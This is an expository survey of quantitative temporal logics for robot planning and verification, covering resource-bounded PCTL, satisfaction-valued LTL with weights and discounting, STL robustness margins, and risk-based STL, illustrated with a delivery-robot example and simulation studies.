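In a three-state example, an agent has to move right twice within four steps, and each move succeeds with probability 0.8. With no limit on energy, it reaches the goal with probability 0.9728. With the limit, its energy starts at 0 and must stay between 0 and 5, and a successful first move takes it to −0.95. An agent that always tries to move right therefore succeeds only if its first move fails and it gains energy where it is, so its probability of success is 0.1536. Yoo and colleagues address this by letting the action depend on the agent's energy. An agent that waits until it has more than 1 unit and then moves right succeeds with probability 0.768.

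For each state, their algorithm computes the probability of success as a function of the amount of the resource. This function is constant between certain thresholds, so the algorithm can represent it exactly without rounding that amount.

The method was tested on a simulated glider in a 10-by-10 hexagonal grid with known winds. The glider had to reach a goal within 30 steps, avoid danger cells and stay between 0 and 30 metres. The policy took the direct route if the glider seemed high enough, and otherwise headed for rising air. More height usually improved the chance of success, but the chance dipped around 9.7 metres, where the policy chose the direct route too early and often failed. Calculations that rounded the altitude to steps of 0.5, 1 or 2 metres could miss such a dip.

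RT-PCTL also distinguishes hard and soft guarantees. A hard guarantee requires every possible next state to meet the probability bound, while a soft guarantee requires the current state and at least one possible next state to meet it. From a starting altitude of 0, only seven combinations of position and direction met a hard guarantee of 0.28. One combination with a success probability of 0.2812 failed because one of its possible next states had a probability below 0.2387. The hard guarantee covers only the next step, so the glider can still reach a worse state later. Yoo and colleagues evaluate a given policy and leave finding the best one to future work.

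### Utility as a truth value

In all these logics, a formula is still true or false, and the numbers appear only in its bounds. Jamroga (2008), in *A Temporal Logic for Markov Chains*, instead makes utility itself the truth value. Each atomic proposition has a value between 0 and 1 in each state, and formulas combine these values:

- ¬φ has the value 1 minus that of φ, "and" takes the lower of two values, and "or" takes the higher;
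- F takes the highest value along a run, G the lowest, and a new operator m the average;
- E takes the highest value over all runs, A the lowest, and a new quantifier M the expected value.

If every proposition is either 0 or 1, M F *ward* is the probability of reaching the ward. A comparison operator turns values back into true and false, so "0.9 is at most M F *ward*" means the same as P≥0.9 [F *ward*]. Jamroga proves that the logic contains CTL* and can distinguish systems that CTL* cannot.

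For the delivery robot, let u be 1 at the ward, 0 at the hazard and 0.3 in all other states, where the medicine is safe but not yet delivered. If a run ends, its last state repeats forever.

| Formula | Meaning | Corridor | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| M F u | expected value of the best moment | 0.985 | 1 |
| M G u | expected value of the worst moment | 0.293 | 0.3 |
| M m u | expected long-run average | 0.978 | 1 |
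| A G u | worst moment of the worst run | 0 | 0.3 |

The choice of operator matters as much as the utilities. Under M F u, a run that ends in a fall still scores 0.3, because the medicine was safe at the depot. Under M G u, a delivery scores no more than waiting at the depot forever. The average avoids both problems, but without discounting it does not depend on how long the delivery took.

For MDPs, Jamroga adds an operator for the value of the best policy. His example is a breeding programme in which three genetic types have fitness values of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.9. If the programme starts from the first type, always mating with hybrids gives an expected discounted average fitness of 0.484, and the best policy gives 0.762.

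Policies in this logic have no memory, so the best one may have to choose at random. Consider a robot that must visit both ward A and ward B and returns to the depot after each visit. Without memory, a fixed choice at the depot would send it to the same ward every time, but if it chooses at random, it almost surely visits both.

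## Degrees of satisfaction in place of true and false

In Jamroga's logic, the values of a formula come from utilities that a designer attaches to the states. Almagor, Boker and Kupferman (2016), in *Formally Reasoning About Quality*, extend LTL in two ways that take the values from the formula itself, so an ordinary model with true and false propositions is enough. In both extensions, a formula has a satisfaction value between 0 and 1 on each run. LTL[F] lets a designer weight and average the parts of a requirement, and LTL[D] lowers the value of an event the longer it takes to happen.

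### Weights and averages in LTL[F]

The F in square brackets is a set of functions chosen by the designer and has nothing to do with the operator "eventually". Each function takes one or more numbers between 0 and 1 and returns another. The value of a formula on a run follows from the values of its parts:

| Formula | Value on a run |
|---|---|
| atomic proposition | 1 if it is true in the first state, otherwise 0 |
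| ¬φ | 1 minus the value of φ |
| φ ∧ ψ | the lower of the two values |
| φ ∨ ψ | the higher of the two values |
| f(φ₁, …, φₖ) | the function f applied to the values of φ₁, …, φₖ |
| X φ | the value of φ from the next position on |
| φ U ψ | the highest value, over all positions j, of the minimum of ψ at j and φ at every position before j |

As in Jamroga's logic, F φ has the highest value that φ takes along the run, and G φ has the lowest. If the only functions are ¬, ∧ and ∨, every value is 0 or 1 and the logic is ordinary LTL.

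Suppose the delivery robot should deliver safely and, less importantly, not come back to the depot first. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the formula is

0.8 · ((¬*hazard*) U *ward*) + 0.2 · X G ¬*depot*

On the run (depot, ward), both parts have the value 1, so the formula has the value 0.8 + 0.2 = 1. On (depot, depot, ward), the until part is still 1, but G ¬*depot*, evaluated from the second position on, is 0 because the robot is at the depot there, so the formula has the value 0.8.

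The formula also gives 0.2 to the run (depot, hazard), since a robot that has fallen down the stairs does not return to the depot. To prevent this, the designer can require safe delivery a second time, outside the average:

((¬*hazard*) U *ward*) ∧ (0.8 · ((¬*hazard*) U *ward*) + 0.2 · X G ¬*depot*)

The minimum now gives every failed delivery the value 0 and leaves the values of 1 and 0.8 unchanged.

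Weights can also show when a requirement holds only trivially. G (*request* → F *grant*) is true of a robot that never receives a request. Almagor and colleagues replace it with G ((⅓ · ¬*request*) ∨ F *grant*). Its value is 1 if grants keep coming forever, 0 if some request never gets a grant, and ⅓ if the requirement holds only because requests stop or never come.

The value of a system is the lowest value of any of its runs. The corridor policy and the lift policy both score 0 on the robot's formula, because each has a run, however unlikely, on which the robot never delivers.

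### Model checking at the cost of LTL

An LTL[F] formula has at most 2ⁿ possible values, where n is the number of operators and propositions in it. An atomic proposition has two values. A function gives at most one value for each combination of its inputs' values, so the number of values it can have is at most the product of the numbers its inputs can have. The until operator takes minimums and maximums of its parts' values, so it adds no new ones.

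The number of possible values can grow exponentially. In the formula ½p₁ + ½(½p₂ + ½(½p₃ + …)), the first proposition counts for a half, the second for a quarter, and so on. The propositions act like the digits of a binary fraction, so almost every combination of true and false propositions gives a different value.

Because there are finitely many values, LTL can express any statement about them. For the robot, "the value is at least 0.8" is equivalent to (¬*hazard*) U *ward*, and "the value is 1" is equivalent to ((¬*hazard*) U *ward*) ∧ X G ¬*depot*. LTL[F] therefore expresses the same yes-or-no requirements as LTL, but it can rank them in a single formula. That formula can be much shorter than the LTL formula for just one threshold.

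Translating an LTL[F] formula into LTL can make it exponentially longer, and the usual automaton for the result would be exponentially larger again. Almagor and colleagues avoid this by building an automaton directly for the runs whose value lies in a chosen set:

- Each state of the automaton assigns a possible value to every subformula. The values must be consistent, so φ ∧ ψ has the lower of the values of φ and ψ.
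- The initial states are those that give the whole formula a value in the chosen set.
- A transition requires the value of X φ now to equal the value of φ in the next state. The value of φ U ψ now must be the maximum of ψ now and the lower of φ now and φ U ψ next.
- For each until formula φ U ψ, the automaton must return infinitely often to states in which φ U ψ has the same value as ψ.

An example in *Model checking Quantitative Linear Time Logic* (Faella, Legay and Stoelinga, 2008) shows why the last condition is necessary. Suppose p is always 0.7 and q is always 0.3. The value of p U q is then 0.3, but 0.6 at every step would also satisfy the transition rule, since max(0.3, min(0.7, 0.6)) = 0.6. That assignment depends on q taking a higher value later, which never happens. The last condition excludes it because 0.6 never equals q's value of 0.3.

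To check that every run of a model has a value of at least 0.8, the algorithm builds an automaton that accepts runs with values below 0.8 and combines it with the model. If the combination accepts no run, the model passes. Otherwise, the algorithm returns an accepted run as a counterexample, which shows how the system can meet the requirement poorly.

Each of the n subformulas can take up to 2ⁿ values, so the automaton has at most 2^(n²) states. This is exponential, as for LTL. The algorithm can generate states as needed instead of storing them all, so model checking needs only polynomial memory, also as for LTL. To find a model's exact value, the algorithm tries the possible values one after another and reuses the memory. Synthesis takes doubly exponential time, the same as for LTL. These results assume that the designer's functions are easy enough to compute.

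Evaluating a formula on one recorded run is much easier and takes polynomial time. On a finite run, Almagor and colleagues give X φ the value 0 in the last state, which has no next position.

### Delay in LTL[D]

The robot's formula has the value 0.8 whether the robot returns to the depot once or a thousand times before it delivers. A designer could add a part for each minute of delay, but a formula with finitely many values distinguishes only finitely many delays.

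LTL[D] solves this with discounting functions. A discounting function η gives a factor η(i) for an event that is i steps away. The factors lie between 0 and 1, strictly decrease and approach 0, as 0.9ⁱ and 1/(i + 1) do. The logic keeps all the operators of LTL and adds an operator Uη for each discounting function in the set D. The value of φ Uη ψ is the highest value, over all positions j, of

min(η(j) · ψ at j, η(i) · φ at i for every i < j).

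"Eventually" with a discount of 0.9 per minute, written F₀.₉, multiplies the value of the event by 0.9 for each minute of waiting. F₀.₉ *ward* has the value 0.9 if the robot arrives at minute 1, 0.9³ = 0.729 if it arrives at minute 3, and 0 if it never arrives. The operator takes the highest discounted value from any single moment, whereas the discounted sums of reward structures add up rewards over time.

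Discounting suits delays better than accidents, because a fall does the same damage whenever it happens. The operator G₀.₉ is defined as ¬F₀.₉¬, so G₀.₉ ¬*hazard* has the value 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 if the robot falls at minute 1, but about 0.90 if it falls at minute 22. The designer can avoid favoring later falls by using (¬*hazard*) U₀.₉ *ward*, which loses value with delay but is 0 for every run on which the robot falls before it delivers.

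### Why thresholds remain checkable

F₀.₉ *ward* has infinitely many possible values, so an automaton cannot have a state for each. But to check a threshold, it only needs to distinguish values above the threshold from values below it. Suppose the value must be above 0.7. If the robot has not arrived yet, each minute divides the value still needed by 0.9:

| Minute | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
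| Value needed from this point on | 0.7 | 0.778 | 0.864 | 0.960 | 1.067 |

At minute 4 the robot would need a value above 1, which is impossible, so the automaton can reject the run. "F₀.₉ *ward* is above 0.7" therefore means that the robot reaches the ward within three minutes. The same argument applies to nested formulas, where each subformula has its own threshold. Only finitely many thresholds can occur before the answer is settled or an ordinary LTL formula remains. For exponential discounting with rational factors, checking a threshold also needs only polynomial memory.

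Thresholds of 0 need separate treatment, because no delay makes the value of F₀.₉ *ward* exactly 0. Consider G F₀.₉ *ward* on a run where the robot keeps returning to the ward but the waits grow without limit. Every wait ends, so each discounted value is positive, but these values get arbitrarily close to 0, so the value of the whole formula is 0. No finite automaton recognizes exactly the runs on which the formula's value is positive. The method still works because an automaton that accepts at least one run also accepts one that ends in a repeating loop, and the waits on such a run are bounded.

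Almagor and colleagues can decide whether a system's value is at least a given threshold, but they leave open how to decide whether it is strictly above that threshold and how to compute the exact value. A binary search over thresholds approximates the value as closely as the designer wants, and seven checks narrow it to an interval shorter than 0.01.

### Why an average makes the problem undecidable

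Many designers would want to average punctuality with another criterion. LTL[F] allows averages and LTL[D] allows discounting, but no algorithm can check every formula that combines the two.

The reason is that an average can compare two counts that have no upper limit. Suppose a run begins with i steps labelled only *a*, then j steps labelled only *b*, then a step with neither label, where i and j are at least 1. The formula *a* U₀.₉ ¬*a* has the value 0.9ⁱ, and *a* U (*b* ∧ (*b* U₀.₉ ¬*b*)) has the value 0.9ʲ. Averaging each formula with the negation of the other, and taking the minimum of the two averages, gives

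½ − |0.9ⁱ − 0.9ʲ|/2.

This is ½ if i equals j and less otherwise (for example, 0.4595 for i = 2 and j = 3), so a threshold of ½ requires the two counts to be equal. A longer formula can use the same comparison to require that a run correctly records every step of a machine with two counters. Whether such a machine halts is undecidable, so model checking is too. The proof works for any discounting function. Multiplying a value by a constant does not make model checking undecidable, because it does not compare two values.

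A designer can still combine discounting with averaging by accepting a small error. If the discount factor is set to 0 once it falls to 0.01 or less, every arrival from minute 44 on counts as 0. The discounted operator then depends on only a finite stretch of the future, so LTL[F] can express it and average it with other parts. For a formula without averages, Almagor and colleagues show that the error is less than 0.01 times the length of the formula, and averaging does not increase it.

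### Earlier quantitative versions of LTL and CTL

In the logic that Faella and colleagues call QLTL, the numbers come from the model. An atomic proposition such as *charged* could have the value 0.6 in one state and 0.2 in another. The formulas combine these values only by minimum, maximum and subtraction from 1, so the result is always a number that occurs in the model, or 1 minus such a number. (Constants for true and false add 1 and 0.)

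One motive for using degrees of satisfaction is that a yes-or-no verdict can flip when a measured value in the model changes slightly. In QLTL, if every value in the model is off by at most 0.01, the result is also off by at most 0.01. Robustness margins apply a similar idea to measured signals, but use signed distances instead of values from 0 to 1.

Faella and colleagues evaluate QLTL with nearly the same automaton as the one used for LTL[F]. They define a system's value as the highest value over its runs, but their algorithm returns the lowest, so a user has to check whether a requirement needs the highest or the lowest. Discounting makes their automaton infinite, and they left that case open. Work on LTL[D] later used thresholds to make the automaton finite.

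In 2005, De Alfaro and colleagues had already published a version of CTL with both discounting and averages. Its model checking takes only polynomial time because each CTL subformula has a single value in each state, so an average only combines two known numbers. For the same reason, an average cannot compare two counts on the same run.

Averages in CTL can be misleading, however, because each E can take its value from a different run. Suppose a robot can visit ward A or ward B, but its battery does not last for both. In the CTL version of LTL[F], where E stands for the highest value over all runs, the formula ½ · EF *A* + ½ · EF *B* has the value 1, because each ward is reachable on some run. In LTL[F], ½ · F *A* + ½ · F *B* has the value ½ on every run that visits one of them. A designer who wants to score what the robot achieves in a single run needs the linear formula, or E(½ · F *A*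 + ½ · F *B*) in the corresponding version of CTL*. Model checking for this version of CTL* needs polynomial memory, as it does for LTL.

### Several agents

A robot's satisfaction value may depend on what other agents do. *Reasoning about Quality and Fuzziness of Strategic Behaviors* (Bouyer, Kupferman and colleagues, 2021) therefore combines LTL[F] with Strategy Logic, which has quantifiers over the strategies of individual agents. In the combined logic, SL[F], "there is a strategy" takes the highest value over an agent's strategies, and "for all strategies" takes the lowest.

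In the main example, a drone carries an object to a rescue point while a hostile drone tries to steal it. The formula *distance* U *safe* has the value 0 if the object never arrives. Otherwise, its value is the smallest distance between the drones before it arrives, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If the distances are 0.8, 0.3 and 0.6 and the object is then safe, the value is 0.3. Maximizing over the carrier's strategies and minimizing over the opponent's gives the distance the carrier can guarantee.

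The order of the quantifiers determines which agents know the others' strategies. The quantifier for a guard drone that helps the carrier normally comes before the opponent's, so the guard's strategy cannot depend on the opponent's. If the guard's quantifier comes after the opponent's, the formula describes a guard that has learned the opponent's plan.

SL[F] can also measure how stable a set of strategies is. One formula gives the most that any agent could gain by changing its strategy alone, and a value of 0 means that the strategies form a Nash equilibrium. The outcome for the whole group can be measured by another formula, which takes either the average or the minimum of the agents' values. Two robots with values of 1 and 0.2 have a higher average than two robots with values of 0.5 each, but a lower minimum.

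Model checking remains decidable, but with one block of strategy quantifiers of the same kind, it takes doubly exponential time in the worst case, and each further nested block can add another exponential. Bouyer and colleagues point out that SL[F] cannot express payoffs that accumulate over an unlimited time, such as a long-run average, because its functions combine only finitely many values.

### What the operators ignore

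A formula can give no credit for partial success even when its values are numbers. If the robot must visit ten wards, F *w*₁ ∧ … ∧ F *w*₁₀ still gives 0 to a robot that visits only nine, because "and" takes the minimum of its parts' values. An average gives that robot 0.9, but it also lets success at nine wards make up for a failure at the tenth, even if the tenth is intensive care. Parts that must hold should therefore be joined with "and", leaving the average for parts that can compensate for one another.

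The operator G ("always") takes the lowest value over time, so its value can be the same for one long delay as for many. Suppose every request for the robot should get a prompt answer, written as G (*request* → F₀.₉ *grant*), where each minute of waiting multiplies the value by 0.9. If the longest wait among a hundred requests is ten minutes, the value is 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35, whether one request waits that long or all of them do. A designer who cares about the difference needs accumulated costs or a long-run average.

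Choosing the weights is a separate difficulty, because the logic does not determine them. If a robot has time to visit only one of two wards, then under the formula λ · F *A* + (1 − λ) · F *B*, visiting ward A scores higher if λ is above ½ and visiting ward B scores higher if it is below. Almagor and colleagues mention their earlier work on generating the weights from sample runs that someone has already given satisfaction values. A nurse may find it easier to rate runs than to choose λ, but the weights still depend on who rated the runs.

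Every discounting function ranks single deliveries the same way, with earlier ones first, so the discount factor matters less when delay is the only criterion. It matters when the designer compares delay with something else or sets a threshold. For example, a threshold of 0.7 allows a delay of three minutes with a discount factor of 0.9 per minute, but 35 minutes with a factor of 0.99.

### A satisfaction value is not a probability

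A satisfaction value of 0.9 and a probability of 0.9 can describe very different robots. If one robot always delivers safely after exactly one minute, F₀.₉ *ward* has the value 0.9 on every run. If another arrives with probability 0.9 and otherwise falls down the stairs, it falls an average of three times a day when it makes 30 deliveries daily.

A satisfaction value of 0.9 can describe a worse outcome than a probability of 0.9. A robot that is certain to fall at minute 22 has a value of about 0.90 for G₀.₉ ¬*hazard*, because the formula gives less weight to later hazards. But a 0.9 probability of meeting a one-minute deadline is harmless if the robot otherwise arrives within two minutes.

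Satisfaction values and probabilities also combine differently. If ten requirements each have a satisfaction value of 0.9, their conjunction also has the value 0.9, but the probability that ten independent events all happen is about 0.35 if each has probability 0.9. If φ has the value 0.5, so does φ ∨ ¬φ, whereas the probability that an event either happens or doesn't is always 1.

A requirement can use both numbers and keep them apart:

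P≥0.95 [((¬*hazard*) U₀.₉ *ward*) ≥ 0.7]

The threshold of 0.7 sets how good a delivery must be, and the bound of 0.95 sets how often the robot must achieve it. A delivery reaches the threshold if it is safe and takes no more than three minutes. The corridor policy achieves this with probability 0.978, which meets the requirement, and the lift policy with probability 0.7, which does not. An expected satisfaction value would combine quality and probability into one number, which could be the same for a robot that is always slightly late and for one that is usually punctual but sometimes falls.

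## Margins of satisfaction for measured signals

LTL[F] and LTL[D] compute their values from propositions that are true or false, so a robot that barely avoids the hazard zone scores the same as one that stays far from it. Signal temporal logic (STL) uses the measured distance, so it gives the two robots different scores.

### Predicates and time intervals

Maler and Nickovic introduced STL in 2004. Its formulas describe signals, quantities that vary over time, such as distance, speed or battery charge. STL replaces atomic propositions with predicates of the form μ(x) ≥ 0, where the function μ maps the state x at a given moment to a real number. If d is the robot's distance from the stair edge in metres, "at least 0.3 metres away" becomes d − 0.3 ≥ 0.

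Each temporal operator also has a time interval:

- F[a,b] φ holds at time t if φ holds at some moment from t + a to t + b;
- G[a,b] φ holds at time t if φ holds at every such moment;
- φ U[a,b] ψ holds at time t if ψ holds at some such moment t′, and φ holds from t until just before t′.

A typical requirement in *Reactive and Risk-Aware Control for Signal Temporal Logic* (2021) is to stay, between seconds 5 and 25, at least 1 metre from a region. In STL, this is written G[5,25] (*distance* − 1 ≥ 0).

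According to Tumova and colleagues, verification and synthesis are generally undecidable for STL because its signals are continuous. They describe metric temporal logic as a compromise that keeps the time intervals but uses atomic propositions, so methods for finite graphs still apply. Evaluating an STL formula on a single recorded run is easy, as is computing the margin by which the run satisfies or violates it.

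### The robustness margin

The robustness margin is a signed number that is positive for runs that meet a requirement and negative for runs that miss it. Yin, Gao and Yu (2024), in *Formal Synthesis of Controllers for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, trace it to Fainekos and Pappas (2009) and to Donzé and Maler (2010). Its rules follow the grammar:

| Formula | Margin at time t |
|---|---|
| μ(x) ≥ 0 | the value of μ at t |
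| ¬φ | minus the margin of φ |
| φ ∧ ψ | the lower of the two margins |
| φ ∨ ψ | the higher of the two margins |
| G[a,b] φ | the lowest margin of φ from t + a to t + b |
| F[a,b] φ | the highest margin of φ from t + a to t + b |
| φ U[a,b] ψ | the highest value, over all t′ from t + a to t + b, of the minimum of ψ at t′ and φ at every moment from t until just before t′ |

A formula is true if its margin is positive and false if its margin is negative. If the margin is 0, the formula can be either true or false. For example, when the distance d to the edge is exactly 0.3 metres, d − 0.3 ≥ 0 is true and its negation is false, but both have margin 0.

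A positive margin also guarantees that the formula stays true if every μ changes by less than the margin at every moment, because a minimum or maximum never changes by more than the largest change in its inputs. Moving the robot by some distance changes d by at most that distance, so with a margin of 0.2 metres, the robot can stray by any distance less than 0.2 metres at every moment and still meet the requirement.

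This reading depends on how the designer writes the predicates. The predicates d² − 0.09 ≥ 0 and d − 0.3 ≥ 0 are true at the same distances. At 0.5 metres, however, the first has a value of 0.16, although the distance can shrink by 0.2 metres before either predicate becomes false. If one predicate is in metres and another in metres per second, the minimum compares numbers with different units, and the designer has to choose a scale for each.

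The margin can also understate how much disturbance a formula tolerates. When d is 0.5 metres, the formula "d is at least 0.3 metres, or it is not" has a margin of 0.2 metres, although no disturbance could make it false.

Time robustness measures how far a run can shift in time and still meet its requirement. Suppose the robot must be at the ward from minute 4 to minute 6 and is there from minute 3 to minute 9. The run could shift up to one minute later or three minutes earlier, so it tolerates a shift of one minute in either direction. A large margin in time does not imply a large one in space, since the robot could spend all six minutes just inside the ward door.

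### One moment decides the margin

Suppose four measurements of the robot's distance from the stair edge are 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.6 metres, and the required minimum is 0.3. The differences are 0.2, 0.1, −0.1 and 0.3, and the smallest of these, −0.1, is the margin for "always at least 0.3 metres away". A robot that stays at 0.2 metres throughout has the same margin, although it is too close at all four measurements instead of one.

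The lowest value is a reasonable measure for falls, because a single step over the edge is enough to cause one. It is less suitable for harm that builds up, such as exposure to noise or heat. Using the lowest value also makes planning harder. Moving the first robot from 0.5 to 0.6 metres at the first moment leaves the margin unchanged, so the margin does not guide an optimizer that works by small improvements towards that change.

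Averaging over time is one remedy, but a plain average can be positive even when a robot broke the rule. The first robot's average difference, for example, is 0.125. Another version keeps the sign correct by averaging only the shortfalls if there are any, with all other moments counted as 0. If there are none, it averages the clearances. However, this version loses the distance guarantee. Clearances of 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.01 metres average about 0.3 metres, but a two-centimetre disturbance at the last moment can break the rule.

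A smoothed margin replaces minimum and maximum with functions that depend on every moment. For the maximum, Tumova and colleagues use a weighted average in which higher values get exponentially more weight:

Σ μ(t) exp(η μ(t)) / Σ exp(η μ(t)).

The weighted average for a maximum never exceeds the true maximum, so it never overstates the margin. The weighted average for a minimum could overstate it, so −(1/η) ln Σ exp(−η μ(t)) is a safer choice. With η = 10, however, four clearances of 0.1 metres score −0.04, so a run that meets the requirement appears to violate it. A larger η reduces this error but makes the score depend sharply on one moment again.

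| Version of "always" | Brief dip to 0.2 m | 0.2 m throughout | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| lowest value | −0.1 | −0.1 | all moments but the worst |
| plain average | 0.125 | −0.1 | the sign |
| average shortfall | −0.025 | −0.1 | the distance guarantee |
| smoothed minimum, η = 10 | −0.119 | −0.239 | accuracy near 0 |

Weighted STL lets a designer give some parts of a formula more importance than others. Multiplying margins by weights keeps their signs, but the results are no longer distances. It can also make the most important requirement look safer than it is, because doubling the stair margin turns a shortfall of 0.1 into 0.2 but also doubles a clearance. A sensible weighting therefore has to treat positive and negative margins differently.

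A planner can also keep the exact minimum and maximum by using binary variables to select the moment that decides each one. Tumova and colleagues explain that this finds the best plan overall if the robot's dynamics and the predicates are linear or convex. The number of binary variables grows with the formula, the length of the run and the number of time steps. Smoothed margins scale better to systems with many dimensions, but the solver needs a good starting point and may stop at a plan that is only locally best.

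### The underwater vehicle

A margin in metres does not show whether the robot can resist a disturbance. Verhagen, Lindemann and Tumova (2024), in *Robust STL Control Synthesis under Maximal Disturbance Sets*, therefore look for the strongest disturbance under which a controller can still guarantee the specification. They present this as a way to decide whether to deploy an underwater vehicle in the current ocean conditions.

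In the first simulation, the vehicle must stay in a region beside rocks from second 7 to second 8 while a current pushes it towards them. In the model, a current from the side pushes the vehicle ten times as fast as one from the front. A trajectory with large margins in space and time goes deep into the region, arrives early and leaves late, but exposes the vehicle's side to the current. The disturbance-robust trajectory has smaller margins, but it points the vehicle into the current, and the vehicle's controller can handle any current of up to 1 metre per second.

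The method treats control as a game against the current. It works backwards from the end of the task and computes the states from which the vehicle can reach the next region on time, whatever the current does. If these states do not cover the whole previous region, the algorithm assumes a slightly weaker current and tries again. The vehicle may never visit some parts of that region, so the result can underestimate the strongest current the vehicle could withstand.

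A second simulation included two ways to complete an inspection, one tolerating currents of up to 0.3 metres per second and the other only up to 0.15. The computation took 93 seconds. The method covers only part of STL and requires non-overlapping time intervals.

Tumova and colleagues also describe a 2025 study in which robots move a free-floating object by bumping into it. The planner can maximize the plan's margin in space, its margin in time, or the error it tolerates in the object's velocity after a bump. On a test platform that simulates weightlessness, the robots still had to replan during the task because the model of the impacts was approximate.

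### Probabilities inside the predicates

Calculating these margins requires the robot's exact distance from the stairs, but the robot can only estimate that distance from noisy sensors. One option is to use the expected margin, but *Control with Probabilistic Signal Temporal Logic* (2015) points out that minimums and maximums make this hard to calculate. For example, if the clearance at each of two moments is independently 0 or 0.2 metres with equal probability, the expected clearance is 0.1 metres at both moments, but the expected minimum is 0.05 metres.

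Sadigh and Kapoor's *Safe Control under Uncertainty* (2015) puts the probability into the predicates instead. In their logic, also called probabilistic STL, a predicate is true at a moment if its inequality holds with probability above 1 − ε. The temporal operators work as usual. Chance-constrained temporal logic, which Jha and colleagues applied to uncertain perception in 2018, uses similar predicates.

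Negation in Sadigh and Kapoor's logic reverses the inequality but keeps the probability bound. If ε is 0.05, a predicate and its negation each require 95% certainty, so both are false when the robot is 80% sure that it is at least 0.3 metres from the edge, as the predicate requires. Formulas that use only "and" and "always" lead to a convex optimization problem if the uncertainty is Gaussian and the predicates are linear. "Or", "eventually" and "until" require binary variables.

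Their main example is a simulated quadrotor that flies to a target below a ceiling whose position it has to learn. At every moment, the quadrotor must satisfy the predicate that it is in the safe region with probability above 0.95. This predicate changes during the flight because a classifier updates its estimate as sensor data arrive. In all their examples, each planning step took less than two seconds.

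### Value at risk and conditional value at risk

A probability bound does not depend on how badly a requirement fails. *Control Design for Risk-Based Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Safaoui, Lindemann and colleagues, 2020) replaces this bound with a general risk measure, which assigns a number to an uncertain loss. For the stairs, the loss X is the shortfall 0.3 − d, which is negative if the robot has room to spare.

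The value at risk of a loss X at level δ is the smallest number t such that X is at most t with probability at least 1 − δ. The conditional value at risk is the average loss in the worst fraction δ of cases. Its general definition is the smallest value of t + E[max(X − t, 0)]/δ over all numbers t.

Suppose two robots each pass the stairs at a distance of 0.5 metres in 96% of cases. In the other 4%, robot A passes at 0.25 metres and robot B reaches the edge.

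| Measure of the shortfall, δ = 0.05 | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| value at risk | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| conditional value at risk | 0 | 0.2 |

The value at risk is the same for both robots because the bad cases make up only 4% of the total, which is less than 5%. The conditional value at risk is higher for robot B because it averages the worst 5% of cases, which consist of the 4% that are bad and another 1% that are ordinary.

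Safaoui and colleagues object to the value at risk because it can be higher for a sum of losses than the total of the losses' individual values at risk. If two independent losses are each 1 with probability 0.04 and otherwise 0, each has a value at risk of 0 at the 5% level. Their sum has a value at risk of 1, because the probability that at least one loss occurs is 7.8%, which is more than 5%. The conditional value at risk does not have this problem.

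Risk-based STL applies the risk measure to each predicate at each moment. The risk of a conjunction is the higher of the two risks, and the risk of a disjunction is the lower. For linear predicates, the result is an ordinary STL formula about the robot's average path, with a safety buffer added to each predicate. For δ = 0.1, the buffer is 1.28 standard deviations if the designer assumes Gaussian noise, but 3 if the designer knows only the noise's mean and variance.

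In the simulations, two robots had to stay close together and avoid an obstacle while one reached a goal. A controller that ignored the noise missed the goal in 84 of 100 runs and sometimes hit the obstacle. With the buffers, the robot reached the goal in 98 of 100 runs, although the risk bound for each goal predicate was a lenient 0.5. Safaoui and colleagues stopped increasing the buffers after the first second of each prediction, which weakens the formal bound for later times.

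### Navigation between light and dark

Risk predicates can also apply to a normally distributed belief. Suppose the estimated distance from the stairs is 0.5 metres, with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres, and δ is 0.1. The margin of the risk predicate is then 0.2 − 1.28 × 0.2 ≈ −0.06. If a better measurement halves the standard deviation, the margin rises to 0.07, although the estimate is still 0.5 metres.

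This explains another result in Tumova and colleagues' light-dark study. The simulated robot had to visit two goals and avoid two obstacles, with the risk from each obstacle measured by value at risk at the 10% level. The planner maximized the margin, and its path led through the light, where the robot could locate itself more accurately, even though the specification did not require it to gather information.

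The planner in that study uses gradients, so it may miss the best plan. *Belief Space Planning for Risk Signal Temporal Logic via Mixed-Integer Convex Programming* (Han, Verhagen and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by describing uncertainty with the precision, the inverse of the covariance matrix. Risk predicates with δ below ½ are then convex constraints. The planner can use a lower precision than the robot will actually have, which makes the rest of the problem convex. Lowering the precision never improves a margin, so the best plan stays the same.

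Han and colleagues compared the two methods on simulated tasks like those in the earlier study. In the first task, the gap between two obstacles was too narrow given the robot's initial uncertainty. Under their plan, the robot detoured to a light, passed through the gap and continued to the farther of two possible goals, which was also in the light. The plan had a margin of 0.146 and took 83 seconds to compute, compared with 0.129 and 170 seconds for the gradient-based method.

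In the second task, the robot had to locate itself before leaving its starting area. The new method found a plan in under six seconds, while the gradient-based method found none that met the specification. The best margin was only 0.005. This value is the smallest of the margins for speed, variance and distance, so it is not a distance.

The plan is guaranteed to be the best one only if the dynamics are linear and future measurements exactly match the predictions. In a real run, measurements differ from the predictions, so the robot's estimated position can leave the planned path.

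### From each moment to the whole run

At any given moment, the value at risk of the shortfall at level δ is at most 0 exactly when the requirement holds with probability at least 1 − δ. Even if this is true at every moment, the probability that the robot fails at some point during the run can be much higher than δ. If the requirement holds with probability 0.95 at each moment and errors are independent, it holds at ten moments in a row with probability 0.60, and at a hundred with probability 0.006.

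If the errors always happen together, for example because the whole map is shifted, the probability for the whole run stays at 0.95. The per-moment bound alone therefore does not determine how safe the run is. Yin and colleagues describe the usual probabilistic guarantee as a bound on the probability that the system satisfies the whole formula. For the robot, this bound is P≥0.95 [G (d − 0.3 ≥ 0)], the kind PCTL uses.

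The union bound connects the two kinds of guarantee. The probability that at least one of several failures occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities, whether or not they are independent. To keep the total at 5% over N moments, the designer can allow a failure probability of 0.05/N at each. The cost is a wider buffer. With a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, the robot's estimated distance must exceed the minimum by the following amounts:

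| Moments | Allowed failure probability at each | Buffer for Gaussian noise | Buffer if only mean and variance are known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 16 cm | 44 cm |
| 10 | 0.005 | 26 cm | 1.41 m |
| 100 | 0.0005 | 33 cm | 4.47 m |

Gaussian noise adds a moderate amount to the required margin. If only the mean and variance of the noise are known, the margin needed to cover a hundred time points could be too large for a robot to use an ordinary corridor.

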